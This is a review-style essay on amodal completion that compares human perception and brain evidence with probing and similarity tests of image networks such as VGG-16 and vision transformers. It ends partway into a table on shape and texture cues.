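# Amodal completion as a test of whether neural networks represent hidden parts of a scene

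## What amodal completion is and what it can test

Amodal completion is the perception of an object as whole even though another object hides part of it. For example, a drawing might show a black square whose corner covers the lower right quarter of a grey disc. The disc's outline stops at the square, and nothing in the drawing shows how it continues. People still see a whole disc behind a square. Hardly anyone sees a disc with a missing wedge that happens to fit the square's corner, though the drawing fits that interpretation equally well. Vision researchers call the object in front, here the square, the occluder.

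Van Lier and Ekroll (2020), in *A Conceptual Playground Between Perception and Cognition*, trace the word "amodal" to the fact that the hidden part of an object is perceived without being seen and has no sensory qualities of its own. Such parts are common in ordinary scenes, since most objects in a room partly cover another and every solid object hides its own back. Thielen, Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, cite evidence of amodal completion in infants about four months old.

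An artificial neural network that answers "disc" when shown the same drawing may internally represent the hidden quarter, or it may have needed only the visible three quarters to answer. Research on human vision provides the pictures for testing this and much of the reasoning about what would count as a pass.

### Illusory contours and educated guesses

In modal completion, people see an edge or surface that is not in the image. The standard example is the Kanizsa triangle, which consists of three black discs, each with a wedge cut out, and three arrowheads between them on a white page. Observers see a bright white triangle lying on top, with crisp edges where the page is blank. The figure also involves amodal completion, because the arrowheads look like the corners of another triangle that continues underneath the white one, and the cut discs look like whole discs that the white triangle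 partly covers.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether one mechanism produces both modal completion, as in illusory contours, and amodal completion. In *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, Weil and Rees (2011) describe Philip Kellman and Thomas Shipley's "identity hypothesis", which holds that the same process joins the edges in both cases and only the depth at which the result appears differs. They cite as counterevidence experiments in which people search more efficiently for modally completed figures than for amodally completed ones. Weil and Rees expect the two to share some early stages but involve different feedback afterward. When testing networks, it is therefore safer not to treat a result on illusory contours as evidence about amodal completion.

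Guessing from knowledge is harder to separate from amodal completion. If a door hides half of a face, the viewer knows that there is another eye behind it. *From Michotte Until Today* classes this as imagination prompted by knowledge, because amodal completion never supplies visible surface features such as colour or texture. Completion can also contradict what the viewer knows. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, reproduce a picture of a repeating pattern of horses and riders in which black boxes cover some of the joins. People see one absurdly long horse behind a box, although they know how long horses are and the rest of the pattern shows the correct completion.

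Researchers disagree about whether mental imagery counts as perceptual. *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception* treats completion as a form of mental imagery and counts imagery as perceptual processing, but it also quotes Vebjørn Ekroll, who places imagery outside perception, next to "cognitive guesswork". The dispute is partly about words. The long horse is still a useful case, because an observer (or a network) can complete it in a way that stored knowledge of horses would not suggest.

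### Three accounts of how people complete

*Complete mergeability and amodal completion* (Tse, 1999) sorts the theories by whether completion is based on local cues in the image, regularities of the whole pattern, or surfaces and volumes that the visual system has to infer.

Local accounts start at the places where outlines break off. Where the disc's edge stops at the side of the square, the two lines form a T, and the stem of a T usually belongs to the object behind. Kellman and Shipley added a rule for which broken edges join up. Two edges are "relatable", and the object completes, if their extensions behind the occluder meet at an angle of 90 degrees or more. In the drawing of the disc, the extensions meet at exactly 90 degrees, so the disc just qualifies. Tse explains that the rule was appealing because one can check it by comparing edge orientations in the image, with fairly simple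 local operations and no knowledge of objects. Filling a gap by continuing the nearest visible edges is called local completion.

Global completion fills the gap so that the whole shape is regular, for example symmetric. For the disc, this gives the same result as continuing the visible edges. The results differ for a square that has a round knob in the middle of its top, left and bottom sides, and a strip covering the middle of its right side so that only the straight ends of that side show. Continuing the edges gives a plain straight side, while symmetry gives a fourth knob. *Perceptual organization and visual awareness* calls patterns of this sort divergent and notes that people can generate both completions, which may compete until one prevails. The best-known formal version of the global view, structural information theory, measures how much information is needed to describe each candidate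 shape and predicts that people will see the one that needs the least. However, Weil and Rees cite cases where observers fail to see the most regular shape available.

Tse's own account is based on inferred volumes. He shows figures in which completion occurs although no edges are relatable, and others in which edges and surfaces are relatable but completion fails, apparently because one surface cannot belong to two bodies. He instead proposes a rule of "complete mergeability", under which people see one object if the partly hidden bodies, extended behind the occluder along the course set by their visible surfaces, would merge with nothing left over. In the simplest case, two aligned flat bars of equal width merge completely and look like one bar. If one bar is narrower, only that bar merges completely, and the impression of a single object may be weaker. In the main experiment, 20 observers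 judged whether one object or two lay behind the occluder in each of 178 printed figures. Tse concluded that similarity of material, nearness and good continuation of volumes all strengthen completion, but that none of them is necessary.

Tse combines the three positions by proposing that local and global cues help construct volumes, and that completion happens among those volumes. But the accounts differ in what a network would need to complete a figure. It could satisfy the relatability rule with small edge filters and no representation of the scene. Tse argues that mergeability cannot be measured in the image, because it is a relation between volumes that are themselves inferred. Completing a straight bar is therefore much weaker evidence that a network represents the hidden parts of a scene than correctly completing a figure where edge continuation gives the wrong answer.

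### Evidence from behaviour and the brain

What people say they see could reflect a habit of speech, so psychologists looked for indirect effects. In the priming test that Peters and Kriegeskorte describe, participants briefly see a partly hidden circle, then judge whether two new shapes are identical. They answer faster when the new shapes are whole circles than when they match the visible fragment. Thielen and colleagues estimate that completion takes 200 to 400 milliseconds for flat pictures, but happens within 100 milliseconds when the two eyes' views give real depth. Hidden notches also slow people down in visual search, a task that researchers have since given to image classifiers.

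Brain studies ideally compare three displays: the object behind its occluder, the whole object in view, and a "mosaic" of only the visible fragments, with no occluder to explain the gap. A brain area seems to represent the completed shape if it responds to the occluded object as it does to the whole one, but it represents fragments if it responds as it does to the mosaic. An area that represents the completed shape does not necessarily do the completing itself, since it may receive the result from elsewhere.

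The best evidence for amodal completion in V1 and V2, the earliest stages of visual cortex, comes from electrodes in monkeys. Thielen and colleagues describe V1 neurons that responded to a bar behind an occluder much as they did to a bar in plain view. Human brain scans are less consistent. In one experiment, V1 and V2 represented fragments when the picture was shown for 100 milliseconds and the whole shape when it was shown for 250, but a later experiment of similar design found only fragments at 300. Results are more consistent in later visual areas. The lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects and their shapes, usually responds to occluded objects as it does to whole ones, though sometimes more weakly. Most studies of a neighbouring region specialised for faces find the same for partly hidden faces.

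Thielen, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Amodal completion across the brain*, tested what information drives these responses. They laid a black rectangle over the middle of familiar fruit and vegetables. For a banana, continuing the outline and knowing about bananas lead to the same long shape. For an apple, continuing the outline gives one stretched apple, while knowing about apples leads to two short pieces with a gap between them. They then showed one of these completions in full view. Brain responses fall when a stimulus repeats, so a smaller response to the second picture suggests that it matched what the brain had already filled in. In the lateral occipital complex of 34 participants, agreement with the outline and agreement with knowledge each reduced the response. The effect came mostly from completions that violated both, which differed from all the others. Early visual cortex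 showed no reliable difference, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because the whole-brain analysis did not find even the ordinary repetition effect there.

The dispute about timing concerns feedback, the signals sent from later areas back to earlier ones. Some V1 neurons in monkeys responded to hidden bars after 80 to 100 milliseconds, no later than to visible bars, which suggests a single forward sweep. In other recordings, the response to occluded objects came 55 milliseconds later than to visible ones, and V2 was active 30 milliseconds before V1, as expected if V2 sends signals to V1. In their review, Thielen and colleagues favor feedback, at least for complex objects, but allow that simple bars may need only short-range connections. In *Feedback from lateral occipital cortex to V1/V2 triggers object completion*, Chen, Weidner and colleagues (2021) report feedback along that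 path, but they used illusory figures, so their result bears on modal completion.

Recognising a partly hidden object and representing its hidden part may be separate abilities with different requirements. The neocognitron, a forerunner of today's image networks, could recognise partly hidden patterns in a forward pass once its designer added a layer to suppress the occluder's outlines, but it needed feedback to restore the hidden parts.

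Aldegheri, Gayet and Peelen (2026), in *Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex*, went beyond partial hiding. They showed people a room with a bed or couch in it. The room began to turn, a grey rectangle covered the furniture, and the room went on turning to a final angle of 30 or 90 degrees, which the viewer could not predict. From that angle, the hidden object would have had either a wide or a narrow outline. A given starting position led to a wide outline after one rotation and a narrow one after the other, so viewers could not infer the outline from the last sight of the object alone or the final view of the room alone. The researchers trained a classifier on brain activity from objects in plain view, without any room, and applied it to the period of hiding. In 30 participants, it identified the hidden outline from activity in later visual cortex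 at better than chance. Average accuracy was about the same in early visual cortex but varied too much to be statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish which of these areas hold the information.

According to the 2019 review, when a later visual area seems to represent a hidden part, the information may come from the visible parts, because neurons there receive input from large parts of the visual field. The same caution applies to image networks, because units in their deep layers receive input from equally large parts of the image.

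### Representations that outlast the input

Peters and Kriegeskorte describe completion as part of a longer sequence, which they illustrate with a golden ball that rolls behind a blue box. While the ball is partly in view, the visual system groups its visible pieces and may complete the rest. These early results are still "tethered" to the input, meaning they are tied to positions on the retina and change with every eye movement. For a few objects, the system also keeps an object file, a record of where the object is and some of its properties. This file can persist after the ball has vanished entirely. It is then untethered, meaning it combines earlier visual input with prior knowledge of how such objects behave, and the present image no longer controls it.

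People keep only sparse records of the objects they track. They can follow perhaps three or four moving objects, even through full occlusion. If the objects suddenly disappear, people recall their positions and velocities far better than their shapes and colours. A system may therefore keep track of a hidden object without holding anything like a picture of it, and an experiment that tests only for a picture will not detect this.

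Peters and Kriegeskorte also explain why the occluder matters. Missing input at the hidden place could be evidence that the object ends there, but it should not count as evidence if something else covers that place, so the system needs a way to discount the gap. This fits the finding that people complete objects behind occluders but not objects with a piece simply deleted. The distinction also matters for networks trained to fill in deleted regions, because no occluder is present to explain the gap.

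In 2021 they concluded that feedforward convolutional networks, which process each image in one pass through banks of small filters, lacked untethered representations and any concept of an object. In *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024), Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, a larger group that includes both 2021 authors, are more cautious about inferring a mechanism from an architecture. They contrast direct mappings from image to answer with inference that draws on a "world model", meaning prior knowledge of possible states of the world or of the causes that produce images. They point out that a feedforward network could in principle do either, so experiments are needed to find out which a given network does. For such experiments, it is more useful to define a world model narrowly, as internal state that represents features of a scene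 or situation, including ones absent from the current input, and that the system's outputs depend on.

### Why a hidden part makes a good test, and how a network can cheat

A black square covers a quarter of the disc, so the pixels there don't show what is behind it. Endlessly many shapes could lie there, but the rest of the scene makes some much more plausible than others. An experimenter can therefore keep the covered region's pixels fixed, change something elsewhere in the picture, and check whether the network's representation of the hidden part changes as it should.

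"Not in the pixels" needs a qualification. A network without randomness computes its internal state from its input, so that state cannot contain information that the whole input lacks. *Before the Choice* (2026), which concerns language models, makes this point and concludes that a researcher who finds an answer inside a model should also measure how well one can reconstruct it from the input alone. The researcher still has to show that the model has worked the information into a usable form.

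A network may answer correctly by using a shortcut, a rule that relies on visible cues without representing the hidden part. Suppose a tree trunk hides the middle of a zebra and an image classifier answers "zebra". The classifier could recognize the zebra from a patch of stripes, and could label a thousand such photographs correctly without representing the flank behind the trunk. It is reasonable to suspect this because convolutional networks rely on texture more than people do. Shortcuts also work for simple shapes, since a network can tell discs from squares by one stretch of curved edge.

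Researchers can fix this by breaking the link between the cue and the answer. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) does this for the related question of which part of an image is the object and which is the background. It trains a readout on natural photographs, then applies it to images with randomly replaced textures. A readout that depended on texture would fail on the new images. In the zebra example, one could give the animal a brick texture or put a striped sofa behind the tree.

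### Tools for looking inside a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The numbers produced by a given input are called activations, and researchers can inspect them to study what the network represents. A vision transformer, now a common design for image networks, first cuts the image into square patches and gives each patch its own list of numbers, called a token. Components called attention heads then move information between patches. Because a head can connect any two patches, the far side of the disc can affect the token for the covered region within a single layer. A convolutional network with small filters needs many layers to connect regions that far apart.

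Many of these networks learn by masked prediction, in which the network predicts withheld parts of an image or video from what is left. This task resembles amodal completion, which is one reason to test such networks. But it also rewards the simplest way of predicting the missing region, which is often to continue the nearest edge or texture.

Researchers use probes to find out what information a network's activations contain. They freeze the network, record its activations for many inputs, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether the shape behind a square is round or pointed. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property. The classifier that identified furniture from brain scans was also a probe, applied to brain activity.

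Probes can flatter a network, because the probe is itself a learner and may have done the work. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task the inputs carry labels assigned at random, so only the probe itself can learn them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure in its original linguistic setting; in general form it reads

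Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 90 percent on hidden shapes and 85 percent on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so its accuracy on hidden shapes is weak evidence about what the network represents. If it scored 55 percent on random labels, its selectivity would be 35 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only weight and add the activations, were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech.

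An untrained network provides another baseline, and a probe can do surprisingly well on one. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a vision transformer for the distance of surfaces in indoor photographs. The average error was 0.875 metres with trained weights and about 1.07 metres with random ones. The random network probably did this well because the bottom of an indoor photograph tends to show nearer things, and a transformer's tokens carry their positions before training. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe explained 91 percent of the variation in its target from the trained image network DINOv3 and 66 percent from an untrained copy. A probe result for hidden objects is therefore hard to interpret without this baseline.

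Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, so researchers intervene on the network to learn whether it uses that information. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component, such as an attention head, and record how the network's behaviour changes. In patching, a related method, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. They can also erase just the information that a probe found, as in the "amnesic probing" that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes. The original work on amnesic probing found that how well a probe reads a property need not match how much the property matters to the task.

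### Four claims that one result can blur together

"The network represents the hidden part" can mean any of four things:

1. A probe can decode the hidden content from the activations.
2. The network's output contains the hidden content.
3. The hidden content depends on distant context and not only on adjacent pixels.
4. The system's behaviour depends on the hidden content.

We can distinguish them using the square with three visible knobs and a strip over its right side. A network could redraw the scene without the strip and also answer how many knobs the shape has.

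Suppose a probe with good selectivity reads "fourth knob" from a middle layer, but the redrawn picture shows a grey smear where the strip was. The content is decodable but missing from the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of gap in a task with competing variables. On trials where a model had answered wrongly, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. For video networks, *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) also distinguishes between probe readings of the encoder and the predictor's output.

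Now suppose the network redraws the shape with a clean, straight right side. This is a sensible way to fill in the hidden part. A minimal pair, two pictures identical except for the one thing under test, can help show what the network based this on. Here, the second picture lacks the three visible knobs but keeps every pixel near the strip the same. If the network draws the same straight side both times, the pair provides no evidence that it used anything beyond the adjacent edges. The same network would have looked faultless if tested only on a disc. People sometimes see the straight side too, so drawing it doesn't count as a failure of completion, but it is weak evidence for a world model because a rule for extending lines would produce the same result.

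A better network might draw the fourth knob only when the other three are visible, so its filling depends on distant context. If it also answers "four" when asked how many knobs there are, that answer may still have a separate source, such as a rule learned in training that shapes with three visible knobs are usually labelled "four". A researcher can test this by ablating the state that carries the hidden knob. If the knob disappears from the drawing while the answer stays "four", the answer did not depend on that state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar separation in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the objects' tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the network's answer. In people, *The neural processes of illusory occlusion in object recognition* showed that brain waves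 could be used to decode whether an illusory shape was present in front of an object, but found no sign that the shape affected how quickly or accurately people recognised the object.

The counting networks also depart from the list's order in the other direction. Patching tokens in their middle layers reversed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those same tokens. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent what is behind the occluder, and an intervention that changes the answer does not by itself show what the altered tokens represented.

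## Notched and occluded shapes shown to image classifiers

An image classifier returns labels from a fixed list, so researchers can't ask it whether a partly covered square looks whole, but they can compare its activations for different pictures. Experiments on human visual search provide suitable pictures and a prediction about which ones should produce similar activations.

### A notch that is hard to find

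Rensink and Enns (1998), in *Early completion of occluded objects*, showed people displays of 2, 8 or 14 items, each made up of a black square and a white disk. On half the trials, one square had a notch cut out of it, and observers had to decide as fast as they could whether a notched square was present. The researchers measured the search slope, the number of milliseconds each extra item adds to the response time. A slope near zero means the target stands out however many other items there are, while a steep slope means observers have to search through the items.

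When the notched square lay apart from its disk, the slope was 7 milliseconds per item with the target present and 8 with it absent. The researchers then moved the square against the disk, so that the disk sat in the notch and the square seemed to continue behind it. The visible black shape stayed the same, but the slopes rose to 36 and 66. With 14 items on the screen, the average time to find the target rose from 617 to 980 milliseconds.

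| Target | Other items | Slope, target present (ms per item) | Slope, target absent (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notched square apart from its disk | Whole squares | 7 | 8 |
| Notched square touching its disk | Whole squares | 36 | 66 |
| Whole square | Notched squares apart from their disks | 20 | 45 |
| Whole square | Notched squares touching their disks | 35 | 83 |
| Whole square partly behind its disk | Notched squares apart from their disks | 64 | 121 |

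Observers had good reason to look for the notch, since it was the only feature that distinguished the target. If early vision supplied them with plain patches of black and white, a notched patch should have been equally easy to find whether or not it touched a disk. It was harder to find when it touched one, so Rensink and Enns infer that some process had already accounted for the occlusion before observers could attend to the items one by one. They call this completion "early" because it is fast and happens across the whole display at once.

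The slopes with the target present also stayed at 5 or 6 when the square overlapped the disk, or lay behind it, with the notch still in open view. This counts against two more mundane explanations they checked, that any overlap between shapes slows people down and that it is hard to attend to something that appears farther away.

Occluders might also slow search simply by cluttering the display. The researchers tested this with black bars split into two pieces separated by a gap. When observers had to find a bar whose pieces had unusual lengths, the slope was 6 with an empty gap, 29 with a flat hexagon in the gap and 46 with a drawing of a solid block there. When they had to find a long bar among single short pieces, the order reversed, with slopes of 32, 17 and 10. Clutter would have slowed both tasks. The effect also depended on contact between the bar and the block. In the first task,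 separating them by 0.2 degrees of visual angle lowered the slope from 46 to 9.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where the target was a whole square partly hidden by its disk and the other items were notched squares. If early vision had filled in the hidden corner, the target should have been about as easy to find as a whole square in plain view, which gave a slope of 20, but its slope was 64. Rensink and Enns concluded that early vision fills in little of the missing outline or surface. They proposed that it instead stops treating the edge between square and disk as part of the square, and links matching pieces on either side of an occluder so firmly that observers can no longer access the pieces quickly. They call this "functional" filling-in. So the best-known search evidence for early completion is mostly about which object an edge belongs to and which pieces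 go together, and it gives little support to the idea that early vision holds a picture of the hidden corner.

Wolfe, Reijnen and colleagues (2011), in *How does our search engine "see" the world?*, describe how attributes that people perceive in a completed object, such as its orientation, may not guide visual search. A search slope therefore measures the information available for finding an object, which may be less than what an observer sees after looking at it carefully.

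### Turning slopes into distances

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, turned this finding and a dozen others from psychology and neuroscience into tests for neural networks. Most of their results come from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet into 1,000 categories. They measured the distance between two pictures in a given layer as the Euclidean distance between their activations, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

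In these terms, the human result says that a whole shape should be close to the occluded shape and far from the notched one. Jacob and colleagues define

Occlusion index = (d2 − d1) / (d2 + d1)

where d1 is the distance between two displays that are equivalent except for occlusion, and d2 is the distance between two displays with the same difference in flat visible features but no occlusion to explain it. A positive index is human-like. (Their methods section prints the numerator the other way round, which would make a negative value human-like, but the version above matches the way they describe their results.) Dividing by the sum keeps the index between −1 and 1, so one can compare layers whose activations differ greatly in size.

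Suppose that in some layer the whole square lies 4 units from the occluded square and 6 units from the notched one. The index is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2. The positive value matches human perception, in which the occluded square looks more like the whole square than the notched one does. If the two distances were swapped, the index would be −0.2. If the notch affected the layer equally in both cases, the index would be zero.

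For people, Jacob and colleagues use the reciprocal of the search slope as the distance, because shapes that are easy to tell apart give shallow slopes. The slopes of 7 and 36 in the table make d2 1/7 and d1 1/36, which gives an index of about 0.67. When the whole square was the target, the slopes were 20 and 35, and the index is only 0.27. Search difficulty, unlike a true distance, depends on which shape is the target. The sign of the human index is therefore more trustworthy than its size, and a network shouldn't be penalized for failing to reach a particular value.

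### VGG-16 fails the test

In VGG-16 the index was negative in every layer, meaning that the activations for the whole display were closer to those for the notched control than to those for the occluded display. This is the opposite of the human pattern. The index rose towards zero in later layers, but not in an untrained copy of the network with random weights, so the rise can't be due merely to later units receiving input from more of the image. Learning to classify photographs seems to have moved the network somewhat towards the human pattern.

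A related test concerned depth ordering. People find it harder to search for a disk in front of a square among squares in front of disks than for an equivalent flat difference. VGG-16 again had a negative index throughout.

Jacob and colleagues counted a network as showing an effect if it appeared in the network's last fully connected layer, which feeds the classification. By this standard, four other convolutional networks trained to classify objects (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152) also failed both tests.

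The black squares and white disks look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet, but this probably doesn't fully explain the failure on occlusion, because the trained networks passed several other tests that used artificial pictures. For example, distances between the networks' responses to lines of different lengths followed the relative difference in length more closely than the absolute one, as they do in people. Jacob and colleagues also found that changing the small elements of a figure affected the late layers of the trained VGG-16 more than changing its overall shape did. This makes the failure on occlusion less surprising, since treating an occluded square like a whole one depends on how the scene fits together.

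*Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks* (ICLR 2026) came closer to the human experiments by testing a model of visual search on four tasks that are standard in research on human completion. The model, which was inspired by neuroscience and built on VGG16, did not complete occluded objects automatically. Neither did a fine-tuned version with a recurrent layer, which lets a network reuse its own earlier activity.

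That second result is relevant to the debate over whether the brain needs feedback to complete objects. It suggests that adding recurrence to a classifier is not enough to produce completion, but it is weak evidence that feedback is useless. One extra layer is a small change to a network whose other layers learned from a task that may never have rewarded completion.

### Fifteen newer networks

*MindSet: Vision* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It is a collection of pictures and code for testing networks on 30 findings from psychology, including Rensink and Enns's. The March 2026 version reports tests of 15 networks on nine of the findings. According to its main text, the networks' responses "showed evidence for amodal completion".

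The test works much like Jacob and colleagues' version. Each occluded picture has a notched counterpart with the same arrangement of shapes, and a baseline picture in which the occluder has moved straight outwards until nothing overlaps. Sometimes the square is in front and sometimes the circle. The researchers did not compute an index. They measured cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of activations and ignores their overall size, and checked whether

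similarity(whole, occluded) > similarity(whole, notched).

Newer architectures do not seem to explain the different result. The 15 networks include vision transformers and several convolutional designs more recent than VGG-16, but an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 appears in both studies, and Biscione and colleagues do not single it out as an exception. Their appendix also discusses the effect in both a convolutional network, ResNeXt-101, and a transformer, DeiT-3, so it is not limited to one kind of network.

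More training data doesn't explain much either. The ResNeXt models were trained on about a billion Instagram images. In ResNeXt-101, the difference between occluded and notched shapes was largest in the early layers and then disappeared. The base version of DeiT-3, which was trained only on the standard ImageNet set, kept a small difference fairly consistently through its layers. The two networks differ in both design and data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if more training images produced completion.

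The choice of layer matters far more. For each network, the main text reports only the layer with the largest difference between conditions. This follows a common practice in comparing networks with brains, where researchers score a network by whichever layer best predicts the neural data. But a deep network has dozens of layers, so even if the difference only fluctuated around zero across them, the largest value could still look like an effect. ResNeXt-101's early layers count in its favour under the main text's rule, but they would not under Jacob and colleagues' rule, because the difference disappears before the end of the network.

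In their appendix, which covers every layer, Biscione and colleagues themselves call it uninformative to pick the layer with the largest effect. They find that most networks show effects in the same direction as people, but that the differences are minimal and inconsistent across layers, and they conclude in a figure caption there that the networks "do not manifest amodal completion". Statistical significance does not help to identify meaningful effects, because nearly every comparison in the study was highly significant. The tests treat pictures as participants, and with so many pictures and much less variation in a network's responses than in people's, even a trivial difference is significant.

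This removes most of the conflict between the studies. But VGG-16 had a negative index in every layer, so the choice of layer cannot explain its result. Most of the newer networks show the opposite tendency in at least some layers. The remaining difference could come from the networks or from details of the pictures, such as how far the occluder moves between the whole and occluded versions. Testing each layer of VGG-16 on the *MindSet* pictures would help to separate these explanations.

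Whether the differences count as minimal also depends on the scale. Pictures that share almost all their content will have high similarities whatever the network does with the notch, so small raw differences are not conclusive on their own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a whole square has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the occluded square and 0.97 to the notched one. The raw difference is only 0.01, but if distance is one minus similarity, d1 is 0.02 and d2 is 0.03, which gives an occlusion index of 0.2, the same as in the earlier example.

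The inconsistency across layers is better evidence against completion, as is a comparison with another test in the same appendix. That test measures whether two joined shapes stay more similar to the original when separated at the joint than when one of them is cut through. In a large ConvNeXt network, the average difference in cosine similarity was 0.125 for familiar shapes and 0.212 for unfamiliar ones. The measure can evidently detect sizeable effects of how a picture divides into objects, but it showed no comparable effect for occlusion.

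Jacob and colleagues suggested that sensitivity to occlusion might emerge if networks had to do something other than classify objects, such as judge three-dimensional shape. The *MindSet* results do not settle this. Some of the 15 networks had learned from images paired with captions rather than by classifying objects, but neither task requires a network to work out which object is in front of another.

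### Shapes that continue in more complicated ways

Squares and disks have such simple outlines that continuing their visible edges is enough to restore the hidden part. In *What do we see behind an occluder?*, Cherian and Arun (2024) asked what happens when the hidden part should share some broader property with the visible part. When a wall hides part of a spiky object, for example, people expect the hidden part to have spikes too, although they can't know where each one is.

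*What do we see behind an occluder?* used pairs of displays whose outlines were identical up to the occluder. The researchers then swapped the hidden portions, so that each visible part had one completion that matched it and one that did not. According to the preprint, the first experiment used shapes with curved or straight corners, and the second used shapes with irregular or symmetric features.

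Participants searched for the odd one out among occluded displays, and also among completed shapes that either matched or mismatched the occluded ones. The experiments tested which completions gave the same pattern of easy and hard searches as the occluded displays. For example, if two occluded shapes were hard to tell apart, their matching completions might also be hard to tell apart, or their mismatched ones might be. In both experiments, the searches with occluded displays agreed better with those for the matching completions.

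Networks trained to categorise objects gave a similar result for the simple shapes but not for the complex ones. Cherian and Arun conclude that the networks seem to extrapolate simple contours but not more complex ones.

An earlier conference abstract, *Amodal statistical completion of occluded objects* (Cherian and Arun, 2021), gives an idea of the size of such effects, though one of its shape sets was different. It compared networks' activations for occluded shapes with their activations for likely and unlikely completions. For shapes that varied in curvature, the correlation was 0.92 with the likely completions and 0.81 with the unlikely ones. For shapes that varied in number, it was 0.77 with both.

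An unlikely completion still contains the whole visible part of the shape, so a network that ignored the hidden region entirely could produce a high correlation like the 0.81 here. Only the difference of 0.11 is evidence about completion, and for the second set the corresponding difference is zero.

Even the 0.11 could arise without completion. If a network registered only the average curviness of the visible outline, it would treat a half-hidden curvy shape as more like a whole curvy shape than like one that is half curvy and half straight, without representing anything behind the occluder. This would be the same kind of shortcut as the one with texture, using curvature instead of stripes. The same objection applies to the search times, since people could also rely on an average of what is visible, but other methods provide independent evidence that people complete shapes. If the networks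 do use a summary like this, it apparently works for curvature but fails for symmetry, which depends on how the parts of a shape relate to one another.

### What similar activations can prove

The distance between two pictures reduces thousands of activations to a single number, and several different processes can make that number small. A network might represent the hidden corner of the square. It might assign the edge of the notch to the disk, as Rensink and Enns think early human vision does, and leave the corner undetermined. Or it might have units that respond to a black notch against the background and stop responding when a white disk fills the notch, which would give a positive index from local contrast alone. So even a large positive index, consistent across layers, would not establish whether the network represented the hidden part.

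Rensink and Enns's other experiments could rule out some of these possibilities. One test would be to move the occluder slightly away from the pieces of a bar, since a tiny gap was enough to stop completion in people. If the network's activations hardly changed, its apparent completion would not depend on contact with an occluder as human completion does. Another test would use both versions of the bar task. If the network completes the bars, an occluder should make its activations more alike for bars with different pieces but equal overall length, and less alike for a long bar and a single short piece. Both changes would be unexpected if a unit were merely responding to the loss of a visible edge.

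Negative results have limits too, because every unit in a layer contributes to a distance computed over the whole layer. If a few units in VGG-16 responded to occluded and whole squares alike, the other units could easily hide that effect. Jacob and colleagues allowed for this in their test of relative size. Only about 7 percent of the relevant neurons in monkeys show that effect, so they restricted the analysis to the strongest 7 percent of cases in the network. They made no such selection for occlusion. The negative index is therefore good evidence that a layer's activations as a whole do not follow the human pattern, but weaker evidence that they contain no information about the hidden shape, which a probe could test.

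Distances also don't show whether the network uses the similarity to classify images. Ablation, which Biscione and colleagues mention as another way to use their pictures, could help test this. If some units respond similarly to whole and occluded shapes, a researcher could remove them and see whether the network gets worse at recognising partly covered objects while still recognising uncovered ones.

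## Recognising partly hidden objects: completed outlines or visible fragments

An image classifier that correctly labels a half-hidden lion could have completed the animal's shape or recognised it from the parts still in view. Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) draw this distinction in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours* and argue that people do both, with completion as the more basic process. They also give an example of how easily a network's recognition can fail. VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, gave "lion" a probability of 0.777 for a photograph of a lion behind thin cage bars. When four wider black bars covered more of the animal, the probability fell to 0.002 and 74 other labels ranked higher.

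In *Finding Closure*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2025) note that a correct label doesn't show whether a network completed the object or recognised it from its visible fragments, but they think a wrong label would rule out completion. That seems too strong, because a network might complete a partly hidden lion and still name the object in front of it.

Researchers can test whether fragments are enough for recognition by destroying an object's overall shape, keeping the fragments and checking whether the network still gives the same label. Evidence that the network completes the object has to involve the hidden region itself, for example by showing that the network's answer depends on where a hidden edge would run.

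### Texture bias and its revision

The best-known evidence that networks can do without overall shape is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019). They used style transfer to make "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent of the time. Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the category, raised its share of shape choices to 81 percent. The bias therefore came largely from the training data.

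Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the design. The borrowed textures also contained colours and bits of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence across the image received more evidence of texture than of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. A conflict between cues also shows only which cue a network favours, and the network may still depend heavily on the other.

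Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline but leaves large parts of the object intact, while a 6-by-6 grid breaks up those parts too. To suppress texture, they smoothed away fine detail while keeping strong edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

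| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
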